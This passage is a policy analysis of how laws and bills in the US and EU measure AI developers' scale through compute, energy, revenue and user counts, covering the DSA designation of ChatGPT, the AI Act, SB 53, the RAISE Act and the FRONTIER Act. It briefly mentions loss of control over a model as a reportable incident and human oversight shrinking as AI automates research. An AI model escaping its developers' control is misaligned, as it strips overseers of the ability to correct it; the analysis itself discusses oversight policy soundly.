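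The *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026*, a bill by Representatives Don Beyer and Nanette Barragán, would reveal more. It was introduced in the House in June, and a Senate version followed the next day. The bill would cover AI data centers with a capacity or peak load above 50 megawatts. Operators would report to the Environmental Protection Agency every year, and the agency would publish the reports except for confidential business information. It could fine an operator whose report was six months late, though the bill doesn't specify an amount.

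The 2024 version of the bill would have created only a voluntary reporting system, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). The current bill is very unlikely to pass before January 2027, when Democrats take control of the House. A reintroduced version may have a better chance in the new House, because Barragán sits on one of the committees that would consider it.

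### From megawatts to operations

The bill is about pollution and electricity prices, but two of the figures it would require could also help a reader estimate compute. One is power usage effectiveness, which is a site's total electricity divided by the part that reaches the computers. The other is performance per watt:

Operations per second = (average power ÷ power usage effectiveness) × operations per second per watt

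A site that draws 100 megawatts on average and has a power usage effectiveness of 1.25 delivers 80 megawatts to its computers. If those computers perform 4 × 10^11 operations a second per watt, the site performs 3.2 × 10^19 operations a second, or about 10^27 a year. That is enough for ten training runs at the old federal threshold.

On the same assumptions, a site at the bill's 50-megawatt limit could complete one such run in about 72 days. The limit is therefore low enough to include sites that matter for frontier training. The 3.5 gigawatts in Anthropic's long-term contracts could complete the run in about a day. A compute threshold chosen in 2023 would therefore need regular updates, which Biden's order provided for.

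The estimate depends heavily on performance per watt, which operators might ask the agency to keep confidential. If a reader knew only that it was between half and twice the assumed figure, the site's yearly total could be from 5 × 10^26 to 2 × 10^27. Changes over time would also be hard to interpret, because an operator that switched to chips twice as efficient could double its compute without using more electricity.

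Power use also can't show whose model is running. The bill would require the data center's operator to report, but frontier developers rent much of their capacity. The figure for a SpaceX site, for example, could include work for SpaceX, Anthropic and Google. A regulator would need a list of tenants and the share each one used. A developer could also spread its work over several unconnected 45-megawatt sites, and the bill wouldn't require reports on any of them.

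Electricity use also cannot show whether the computers are training a model, serving customers or doing internal research. Hourly readings might help distinguish these uses, because customer demand probably rises and falls with the working day while a long training run is steadier. The annual totals in the bill would not show that pattern.

Electricity would work better as a check on compute reports than as a replacement for them. If a developer reported 10^26 operations in a year at a site whose power use could support 10^27, a regulator could ask how the remaining capacity had been used. The Commerce rule contained no such outside check. Chaudhry proposed one based on hardware. Chipmakers would report large sales and data centers would report how many chips they held, and officials could compare both with developers' reports.

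## User counts and model documentation in European law

Two European Union laws already require some AI developers to count their users or record their compute. The Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 makes online platforms and search engines publish how many people in the EU use them, and OpenAI publishes such a count for ChatGPT's search feature. The AI Act of 2024 makes developers of general-purpose models record the computing power and energy that went into each model, but they don't have to publish those records.

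### Who counts as a user

Article 24 of the DSA, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires platforms and search engines to publish their average number of monthly "active recipients" in the EU at least every six months. The average covers the previous six months. A national regulator or the European Commission, the EU's executive, can ask for an updated number and for an explanation of the calculation, with supporting data.

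The Commission can designate a service as "very large" if it reaches 45 million people a month, or 10 percent of the EU's population (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). A designated service must assess and reduce the risks it creates, pay for yearly independent audits, give researchers access to data and pay the Commission a supervisory fee.

On a platform, anyone who sees or posts content is an active recipient. On a search engine, only people who submit a query and see the results count. *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023), non-binding guidance from European Commission staff, tells companies to include people without accounts and to count a person once even if they use both a phone and a laptop. But companies may not track people in order to remove duplicates. A company that can identify bots may leave them out, but doesn't have to. If it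 finds 5 million bots among 48 million apparent users, it can therefore report either 48 million, which is above the threshold, or 43 million, which is below it.

The guidance is also unclear about the period. Article 24 calls for a monthly average, but one answer in the guidance describes the figure as covering everyone who used the service at least once in six months. If 35 million people use a service every month and another 30 million each use it in only one of the six months, 5 million per month, the monthly average is 40 million but the six-month count is 65 million. The monthly average is the better reading of the law, and OpenAI uses it.

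Some companies don't publish an exact user count. Hoppy's *Digital Services Act* (2024) says only that the company's count is "well below 45 million", whereas the German software company SAP reported 221,338 in its *Monthly Active Recipients According to the DSA*. Hoppy's statement is enough to show that it doesn't qualify as very large, but not to calculate a rate of incidents per user. Wouter Seinen, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Digital Services Act 'active recipients' guidance fails to illuminate*, thought the guidance did little to clarify what companies had to report.

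Nobody routinely checks the user counts of services below the threshold of 45 million users. Companies don't have to send these counts to a regulator unless one asks, and yearly audits start only after designation. The checks are therefore weakest for companies just under the threshold, which have the most to gain from a low count. The Commission can rely on other data if it doubts a figure, but it must let the company respond first.

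### ChatGPT's search users

OpenAI has reported the following counts for ChatGPT search. The first two come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, the third from Travel Tomorrow, the fourth from Brandstätter's *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (2026), and the latest from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

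| Period ending | Average monthly users in the EU | Share of the 45 million threshold |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million | 25% |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million | 92% |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million | 268% |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million | 354% |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million | 412% |

A six-month average falls well below current use when a service is growing this fast. If growth was fairly smooth, ChatGPT search probably had more than 60 million EU users in March 2025, but its six-month average was still below 45 million. A rule based on the latest month would have covered it one reporting period earlier.

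The Commission then took much longer to act than the averaging can explain. OpenAI had published a count far above the threshold by October 2025, but the Commission was still assessing the service at the end of April 2026, Brandstätter reported. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said officials had to decide case by case whether the DSA covered large language models, according to GDN Online. On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, based on the user count OpenAI had declared, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot it designated, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A “Very Large Online Search Engine” In The EU*. The additional duties apply from January 2027, about fifteen months after the end of the first period in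 which the count exceeded the threshold.

The hard question was whether ChatGPT was a search engine, which the DSA defines as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. The DSA predates ChatGPT. A law written for AI models could avoid most of this delay by naming the products it covers.

The count also leaves out much of what people do with ChatGPT. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out that search users are only part of its European audience, because the chatbot often answers without searching the web. Someone who asks about a drug's side effects is a search user if ChatGPT looks them up online, but may not be counted if it answers from what it learned in training, even though a wrong answer could do just as much harm. The count also excludes people who use OpenAI's models through another company's software.

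It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, wrote that it applies to the part that retrieves information, not the chat function. She also argued that calling ChatGPT a platform would have protected OpenAI from legal liability. Vermeulen and Lemoine thought the Commission did not appear to have separated the two functions, and that OpenAI might have to assess the chat function as a system related to search. If they are right, a count of search users could bring the whole product under supervision without measuring how many people use the whole product.

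OpenAI says it calculated the average solely to comply with the DSA and that nobody should rely on it for other purposes. The warning is reasonable, since the legal definition fits a search engine better than a chatbot, but it applies to the only compulsory usage figure for a leading AI product.

### Zalando's 83 million visitors

Courts have already dealt with services that the DSA only partly covers. Zalando, a German online fashion shop, sells its own stock and also lets other companies sell through its site. Only the sales by other companies make it an online platform under the DSA. The Commission counted all of Zalando's monthly visitors, more than 83 million. Zalando said that only about 30 million should count, an estimate based on the value of the outside sellers' sales.

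Sales are a poor measure of how many people see a product, because a shopper might look at ten pairs of shoes from outside sellers and then buy a pair from Zalando itself. In September 2025 the EU's General Court ruled for the Commission, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal against the designation* (2025). Zalando could not tell which visitors had seen outside sellers' products, partly because some products had one page for all sellers and shoppers learned the seller's name only after choosing a size. The Commission could therefore assume that all visitors had seen those products.

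Zalando appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, on November 13, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Zalando filed appeal before Court of Justice of the European Union*. It argues, among other things, that the lower court wrongly presumed what users had seen and reversed the burden of proof, as MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026) reported.

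If the ruling stands, it will give companies a reason to keep good records, since a company that can't separate the covered part of its service risks having all its users counted. OpenAI can evidently separate search from chat, because it publishes a figure for search alone. A law on AI usage could similarly require, for example, that a developer that can't tell medical conversations from others report the total as an upper limit.

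### The fee cases and the need for a legal method

Zalando also complained that the lack of a common counting method led to inconsistent application of the law, according to heise online's *Classification as VLOP*. The Commission had run into the same problem when it divided the cost of supervision among the designated services. Each service's fee depends partly on its number of users, so one company's counting method affects what the others pay.

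Suppose the Commission has to divide a €12 million bill between two services that each have 60 million users. The first removes duplicates and reports 60 million users, while the second counts devices and reports 90 million. If the Commission divided the bill by reported users, the first would pay €4.8 million and the second €7.2 million, although they reach the same number of people.

To divide the 2023 fees among companies, the Commission instead used estimates based on data from SensorTower and Similarweb, two companies that measure traffic to apps and websites. It said it couldn't reliably compare the counts from the first round of compulsory reporting in the time available, because companies had used different methods and data sources and some had claimed confidentiality.

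Meta and TikTok challenged their fees, and in September 2025 the General Court of the European Union annulled both fee decisions. In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the court accepted that the Commission could use a common method and outside data. But it ruled that the method was an essential part of the fee, so the Commission should have set it out in a delegated act, a type of EU regulation that Parliament and the member states' governments can block. The Commission had only attached the method to each company's fee decision.

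The Commission objected that it might have to update a detailed method every year. The judges replied that the DSA provides for delegated acts because markets and technology change. They also held that "active recipient" must mean the same thing for fees as for designation, so a method the Commission adopts for one purpose should also affect the other.

The judges did not decide whether the outside estimates were fair to the companies (Tar and Newman, 2025, *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved*), so any replacement method could face another challenge. The Commission also had some warning, because while the fee rule was still a draft, the trade association CCIA (2023) asked it to clarify how it would calculate the fee.

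The companies did not get their money back immediately, because the General Court kept the fee decisions in force while the Commission fixes the method, for up to 12 months after the judgment becomes final. The Commission has appealed both rulings, so that period can't begin until the appeals end. At the end of March 2026 the two appeals were among eleven pending cases over the fees, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). Google, Amazon, Zalando and the pornography site Stripchat had also sued. All the companies had still paid their 2025 fees on time, a total of €54.8 million.

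A law on AI reporting should therefore settle the counting method before the first reports are due. Legislators could define a user, the period and the products covered, and let a regulator update technical details, such as how to identify bots, through a formal rule. If they left the whole method to the regulator's decisions about individual companies, any developer that disputed its count would have good grounds to sue. The definitions are harder to write for AI because one business customer might run thousands of software agents that look like users. A developer that excluded these agents would report far fewer users than one that counted them.

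### Compute and energy under the AI Act

The AI Act requires information about models rather than their users. Under Annex XI, providers of general-purpose models must document details including the model's size, its training time, the computing power used in training and its known or estimated energy consumption. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source license are exempt from this duty unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

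A model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the abandoned American rule. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. It must also test the model for dangerous behavior, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 give two ways to estimate training compute. A provider can start from its hardware and multiply the number of chips by their running time, maximum speed and average utilization. Or it can start from the model. For a typical language model, the formula is approximately:

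Training operations = 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Training a model with 200 billion parameters (essentially its weights) on 15 trillion tokens would take about 1.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the threshold. The guidelines allow a 30 percent margin of error, so the true figure could be from about 1.3 to 2.3 × 10^25. An official with access to both kinds of data could use one estimate to check the other.

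Energy use could provide another check on the compute figure, but Annex XI weakens it. A provider that doesn't know how much energy a model used may estimate it from the compute, in which case the two figures would agree even if the compute figure was wrong. Meter readings from the data center would avoid this problem.

### The documentation form

The Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts for the Commission and published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. Its Model Documentation Form combines the Annex XI information with the information developers must give companies that build products on their models. Developers enter the compute and energy used in training to at least two significant figures and describe how they measured them.

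The form also requires the compute needed for a sample task, such as generating 100,000 tokens. This measures how much work the model does per answer, but not how many answers it gives. If the 200-billion-parameter model needs 4 × 10^16 operations for 100,000 tokens and generates 10^15 tokens in a quarter, then serving its users takes:

(10^15 ÷ 10^5) × 4 × 10^16 = 4 × 10^26 operations

That is more than twenty times the compute used to train it. A regulator could do this calculation if it had the token count, but the form doesn't cover token counts or the compute the developer uses for internal research with its own models.

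Developers must keep the form up to date but don't have to file it regularly. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can request information from the form, and national authorities must make their requests through the AI Office. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only what is necessary. Officials who receive the information must protect trade secrets. Companies that build on the model receive technical information but not the compute or energy figures. The Code encourages developers to consider publishing parts of the form but doesn't require it.

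This arrangement protects companies well, but an official has to know what to ask for and when. Quarterly reports would show a sudden rise in compute without anyone having to suspect it first. The AI Act's main automatic warning is the notification at 10^25 operations. A developer whose models have all passed that level could use a hundred times as much compute on the next one without triggering a different threshold.

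### Ten thousand business users

The Commission can also use the criteria in Annex XIII to classify a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as a systemic risk. Most of these criteria concern the model itself, such as its size, training data and test results, but two concern its reach. The Commission may consider the number of registered end users, for which the Act sets no threshold. It must also presume that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

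That presumption doesn't automatically make the model a systemic risk, because reach is only one of the criteria. It would matter most for a small, cheap model that thousands of businesses had adopted. The model might be less capable than the leading ones, but a fault in it could affect hospitals, banks and shops on the same day. Ten thousand businesses is also a low threshold in an economy with more than 30 million.

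The Act doesn't explain how to count these users. Businesses that buy Claude through a cloud marketplace may register with Amazon or Google instead of Anthropic. Anthropic might leave them out, or count them and include some twice because they also buy from it directly. A software company that builds Claude into a product used by 50,000 other firms could count as one business user. If the Commission relied on this criterion to classify a model, it could face the same arguments that Zalando and TikTok have made.

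Annex XI doesn't require developers to report either count. The Commission can demand information from a developer, but it would first have to suspect that a model had reached enough businesses to matter. Adding the two counts to the documentation form would be a small change and would give the Commission the figures its criteria depend on.

### What the Commission has done with the figures

User counts under the DSA have changed which companies the Commission supervises. The Commission removed Stripchat's designation in 2025 and designated WhatsApp in January 2026. After the August 2026 decisions, there were 28 designated services, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*.

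Grok is the best example involving an AI model. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings against the social network X over its use of Grok in the EU, including the risk that people would use it to make manipulated sexual images. X had to assess and reduce such risks because it had enough users to count as a very large platform. The user count didn't reveal the problem with the images, but it gave the Commission the power to act on it. The duties to assess and reduce risks would not have applied if Grok had been available only through a separate app with 5 million users.

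Designation can also help people outside government. Vermeulen and Lemoine noted that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch was using the DSA's researcher access to investigate whether Google's AI-written search summaries take readers away from news sites. Researchers will be able to request data about ChatGPT once OpenAI's new duties begin.

Using these powers takes a large staff. The Commission spent €42.6 million on the DSA tasks covered by the fees in 2025, employed the equivalent of about 138 full-time staff on them and sent companies more than 80 requests for information. Most of that work went into risks and complaints, which the Commission couldn't have learned about from user counts alone.

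The effects of the AI Act's records are much harder to judge. The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until August 2, 2026. A fine can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to document models already on the market when the duties began. Because the records are confidential and the Commission doesn't have to announce its requests for them, outsiders can't tell whether an official has used a compute figure unless the Commission makes a case public.

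Companies have complained more about the AI Act as a whole than about these figures. Meta refused to sign the Code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it didn't commit to using the documentation form. Both companies still have to comply with the Act itself. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments, the Digital Omnibus, mainly to delay the rules for high-risk uses of AI such as hiring. It did not propose changing the compute, energy or reach figures in Annexes XI and XIII.

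Producing those figures probably costs developers little, since they have to track their chips and training runs closely anyway. Confidentiality is a more serious concern, because the full form includes details of a model's design and training data. But the EU could require developers to publish total training compute and energy use while keeping the rest confidential.

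## American frontier AI laws and bills, 2025 to 2026

California and New York both use revenue and compute to decide which AI developers their frontier laws cover, but neither state requires developers to report their revenue, total compute or number of users. The main bills in Congress work the same way. Each developer determines for itself whether it meets the thresholds, and those that do report mainly on their safety plans and serious incidents. The few proposals that go further call for compute figures, but none clearly calls for user numbers or revenue.

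### California and New York

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to definitions published by the California Department of Technology, that total includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run, a point the abandoned federal rule left unclear. A "large frontier developer" is one that has trained such a model and, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

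Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amended act copies the two thresholds and most of the duties in California's law. It takes effect in January 2027.

In both states, every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, with details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must also publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and they must summarize the results of those assessments. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. Developers don't have to state how much compute they used to train a model.

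Developers must report incidents to the state within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours in either state when someone's life is in immediate danger. New York counts a loss of control over a model as reportable only if it causes death or injury, so its office may receive very few reports. A rate per million sessions would mean little for events this rare. Usage figures are most helpful for common harms, such as bad medical advice, which these laws don't try to measure. This probably best explains why neither legislature asked for usage figures.

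The requirement closest to a regular report on scale is that large developers must send the state a summary, normally every three months, of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. In California the developer can choose a different reasonable schedule, while in New York the state office must agree to it. The summaries are confidential. Because they describe risk, a developer could increase its internal use tenfold without mentioning it in the summary, provided it still judged the risk acceptable.

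Unlike California, New York bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which they must renew at least every two years. The statement gives the company's names, addresses and contacts. A private company must also name every owner of 5 percent or more, while a publicly traded company must name only owners of 50 percent or more.

None of this measures size, but the statement must also contain "all the information required by the office", so the state's financial regulator, which houses the office, could probably add a question about revenue or compute without a new law. It may soon need to ask, because large developers must pay the office's running costs in "pro rata shares". The section on fees doesn't specify what the shares should be proportional to. If the office chooses revenue or usage, it will need comparable figures from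 every developer, and it could face the kind of dispute that Meta and TikTok took to court in Europe.

### Two House bills

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and added a revenue test for every covered company. A developer with $50 million or less in annual revenue would have had no duties, and the main duties would have started above $500 million.

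The draft's provisions on usage were in its chapter on jobs. One section would have created voluntary partnerships for reporting and sharing data on AI use, with $7 million through 2030. Another would have had the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics add questions about the frequency and intensity of AI use to their existing surveys. Surveys can measure use of every developer's products in the same units, but people often don't know which company's model is inside the software they use. Surveys would also miss agents that run unattended overnight.

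On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a narrower bill that grew out of the draft, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill has three levels, and each adds to the duties of the level below.

- A frontier developer has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. It must publish a report with each new model and report incidents within 72 hours.
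- A large frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. It must publish a safety framework, have an outside auditor check every year that it follows the framework, and register with the Commerce Department.
- A very large frontier developer has passed $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in development spending over the same period. A licensed verification organization must continually assess whether its safety measures are good enough, and report at least every six months.

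The yearly registration covers almost the same facts as New York's statement and includes no measure of size. Large developers would also send Commerce a quarterly summary of risks from internal use. The wording is slightly stronger than in the state laws because it requires a summary of "an assessment", which seems to imply that the developer has made one.

The bill would give officials much stronger powers than either state law. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal only on a fresh finding. Unlike most disclosure rules, the bill would therefore give an official the power to change what a developer does. But the official would receive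 no routine figures showing, for example, that a developer had tripled the compute it gave to automated research, and would have to learn of it from a verifier, an incident report or a whistleblower.

Commerce could fill some of this gap by regulation, but only if officials think to do so. The bill lets the department require additional information in incident reports, which could include the number of users or sessions affected. The department could also add items to the reports that very large developers file after each assessment.

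The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the target. The Act would probably prevent California from adding compute figures to its internal-use summaries. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the June draft could also override all three state laws.

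### Bills in the Senate and the Federal Trade Commission

In September 2026, Senators Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford, two Democrats and two Republicans, announced an AI transparency bill. The bill would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies, according to *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026).

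The House already had a bill with the same enforcer, introduced on March 26 according to Bill Sponsor's *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026). According to the law firm Alston & Bird, a version of the bill would require disclosure of information on the computing power used to train and run a model, which makes it the main exception among the bills in Congress. The phrase "run the model" could mean the total compute for all answers, which would show how much people use the model, or the compute needed for one answer, as on the European documentation form, which would not.

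In the Bloomberg Government article *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*, the technology trade group TechNet said its members support federal transparency rules. Neil Chilson, a former FTC chief technologist, thought companies might be wary of letting the FTC write those rules.

Other senators were working on controls rather than disclosure. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described talks about letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). In October Senator Maria Cantwell published a rival plan for mandatory safety standards and continuous independent testing, as reported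 in Stiffler's *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI* (2026).

None of these bills has become law. LegiScan listed the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Like the AUDIT AI Act, it will lapse in January unless it passes.

### Compute figures for internal deployment

The most detailed proposal for compute reporting is *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for a federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The law would cover companies that have trained, or started training, a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It was still a proposal when DiMolfetta (2026) reported on it on October 26 in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*.

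These companies would file confidential quarterly reports on how far AI has automated their own research, and would report any major change within four business days. Both requirements are adapted from the SEC's rules for listed companies.

Companies would mainly report the share of compute devoted to autonomous work in each category of research. They could add their own estimates, such as the number of human working hours the AI replaced, but only as a supplement, because an auditor can check a compute log more easily than an estimate. They would also report how much of the AI's work a human had examined. If a developer's models produce 1 million pieces of research work in a quarter and staff examine 20,000, the review rate is 2 percent. If output then rises to 5 million and staff examine the same number, the rate falls to 0.4 percent, and a regulator has good reason to ask whether humans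 still control the research.

The blueprint gives three reasons for singling out automated AI research. It could speed up every other danger, including weapons and cyberattacks. Human oversight shrinks as automation grows, so rules are easier to set up early. Governments also need evidence on whether AI that improves AI leads to runaway progress or stalls. Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that dramatic acceleration might be imminent but gave no figure for it, whereas under the blueprint the government would have had quarterly measurements.

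But a share of compute can mislead without the total. If a developer's total compute triples, the share used for autonomous research can fall from 30 to 20 percent even as the amount doubles. The blueprint leaves detailed measurement rules to the regulator, which should require developers to report both the share and the total.

In April 2026 Charnock and colleagues also proposed that developers disclose information about internal deployment, including usage. It would be useful for companies to report the number of tokens their models process for their own staff and research systems as well as their compute, because the token count would help distinguish running existing models from training new ones. Companies would not need to make either figure public.

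The table compares the laws and proposals. "Main duties" means a published safety framework and, except in the June draft, regular reports.

| | Status in December 2026 | Who has the main duties | Scale figures reported | Regular reports | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force | 10^26 operations and over $500 million in revenue last year | None | Internal-use risk summary to the state, normally quarterly | Not required |
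| RAISE Act (New York) | In effect from January 2027 | Same as California | None, but the state office may add questions | Same summary, plus an ownership statement every two years | Not required |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Same as California | None; voluntary program on AI use | Confidential channel for internal-use risks, with no fixed schedule | Licensed verifiers |
| FRONTIER Act | In a House committee | 10^26 operations, over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in development spending over three years | None | Quarterly internal-use risk summary and yearly registration, to Commerce | Yearly audit of safety practices; licensed verifiers for the largest |
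| Coons, Britt, Schatz and Lankford bill | Announced September 2026 | Certain AI companies | Unclear | Unclear; the FTC would enforce | Unclear |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation blueprint | Proposal | 10^26 operations and at least $100 million a year on training | Shares of compute doing autonomous research | Quarterly and confidential, to a federal regulator | Government examiners |

### Why regulate companies instead of models?

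Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for thresholds based on company size in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They wrote that training compute was becoming a worse guide to a model's abilities, partly because developers had learned to improve answers by letting a model work on a question longer. They also noted that some dangers come from what a company does as a whole, including how it guards its research secrets and uses models it hasn't released. They suggested, as an example, a threshold of $1 billion a year in spending on AI research and development.

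A per-model compute threshold can miss a large company. A developer that trains ten models with 9 × 10^25 operations each uses 9 × 10^26 operations in total without producing a frontier model. A spending threshold would cover that developer and exempt a university or start-up that happens to train one large model.

A weakness in their argument is that a small team could find a much cheaper training method and build a dangerous model while staying below any spending threshold. This is a good reason to keep a separate test based on what a model can do, but not to ignore the companies known to be spending billions.

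Every state law and bill in the table with a known threshold combines the two approaches, applying its size test only to companies that have a frontier model. So none of them would cover the ten-model developer. Officials could not easily correct this under the FRONTIER Act, which lets Commerce raise the thresholds but not lower them. If better methods let a developer build an equally capable model with half the compute, Congress would have to change the law to cover that model. The Americans for Responsible Innovation blueprint would let the regulator adjust the threshold and eventually define frontier models by capability.

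In its July 2025 framework, Anthropic suggested two example thresholds for covering companies, either about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. Its own annual revenue run rate that month was $4 billion, so the proposed rules would clearly have covered it. Whether revenue is an alternative test or a requirement matters more than the amounts. A laboratory might raise $20 billion, train a frontier model and sell nothing. It would meet Anthropic's spending test, but not the revenue test that California, New York and the FRONTIER Act all require for their main duties. Those duties are partly meant to address models used only internally, as this one would be.

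### How can a regulator check a private company's revenue?

The largest developers' revenue hardly needs checking. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion in November 2026, 100 times the state threshold of $500 million, so even a leaked figure that was wrong by half would show that the company was over it. It is harder to tell whether smaller private companies that have trained a frontier model are over the threshold when their revenue is close to it.

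The RAISE Act and the two House bills refer to gross revenue without defining it, so it is unclear whether the developer or the cloud company counts as the seller when customers buy a developer's models through a cloud company. If customers spend $2 billion this way and the developer is the seller, it records the full $2 billion. If the cloud company is the seller, the developer records only its share, which would be $400 million on the terms reported for OpenAI's Azure sales, and it would avoid the main duties.

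The FRONTIER Act's spending test is even harder to check. The bill counts money when a company pays or owes it, whatever the accounting treatment, so a developer can't stay under the $1 billion limit by spreading the cost of its chips over five years. But only spending on development counts. If a company buys $1.6 billion of chips and uses half for development and half to serve customers, only $800 million counts and the company isn't covered. It would be covered if it classified 65 percent of the use as development, because $1.04 billion would then count. To check the split, an official would need a breakdown of compute by purpose, which the bill doesn't require anyone to report.

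The audits would not help at this stage either. Under the FRONTIER Act they begin only after a company qualifies as large, so no auditor would examine a company that has wrongly left itself out. A company that failed to register could owe $10,000 a day, but someone would first have to notice that it should have registered.

A simple solution would be to require every company that has trained a frontier model to file a yearly certificate, signed by its financial auditor, stating whether its revenue is above or below the threshold. The certificate needn't give the exact amount. Officials could ask for the full accounts of any company within, say, 20 percent of the threshold and compare them with the payments that cloud partners report. This would cover few companies and cost them little, since investors normally expect audited accounts from companies this large.

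California could consider something like this when it reviews its definitions. Its Department of Technology must recommend any changes to them by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. The department must take into account whether people outside the company can verify who is covered, and must favor definitions that a developer can apply before it starts training. These aims conflict somewhat. A company can easily know its previous calendar year's revenue before training, but that figure isn't public if the company is private, and it goes out of date quickly.

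The FRONTIER Act would cover fast-growing developers sooner than a test based on the previous calendar year, because it recalculates their revenue over the previous three years on the first day of each month. Anthropic had revenue of $4.6 billion in 2025, and about $770 million a month by December. It would have crossed the bill's $5 billion threshold by February 2026 at the latest. A $5 billion test based on the previous calendar year wouldn't have applied to it until January 2027.

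### The burden on small firms

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with investments in many AI start-ups, has long argued that AI rules favor big companies. A large developer can spread the cost of lawyers and compliance staff over billions in sales, while a start-up may have to take the same money from its engineering budget. If compliance costs $2 million a year, that is 20 percent of revenue for a company with $10 million in sales and 0.4 percent for one with $500 million. The argument is sound but incomplete, and it fits what Breuer found about audits in Europe.

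But it has little force against the main duties in these laws, which apply only to developers far larger than a normal start-up. Supporters quoted by Capitol Releases praised the FRONTIER Act for focusing on "the handful of companies pushing the frontier". To reach even the bill's lowest level, a developer must do a training run that would have cost about $139 million on the assumptions used earlier for the federal compute rule.

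The objection is more convincing at that lowest level. The June draft exempted any company with $50 million or less in revenue, but the FRONTIER Act dropped that exemption for model and incident reports. The cost of computing also keeps falling. If the same run costs a quarter as much in a few years, a well-funded start-up could reach the threshold for about $35 million, unless Commerce raises it by then.

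Fine-tuning could cause problems sooner, because the FRONTIER Act counts the original training run together with later modifications. A start-up that adapts someone else's downloadable frontier model might be unsure whether it has become a frontier developer, even though it used only a tiny fraction of the compute. Congress could copy the clearer wording of the state laws, which count the compute that the company itself has used or intends to use.

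Andreessen Horowitz has also complained about the cost of following different rules in different states. A revenue threshold doesn't solve this for companies above it, but a federal law would. Under a compromise in the Americans for Responsible Innovation blueprint, a company that complies with an equally strict federal rule also satisfies the state one. States could still set stricter rules, so some of the cost would remain.

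The concern about small firms is easy to address when the reports cover only scale. A rule could apply only to companies that already have the main duties, and require totals they must track to run their business. The firms that Andreessen Horowitz worries about would file nothing, or at most the yearly certificate.

### Records made at the time

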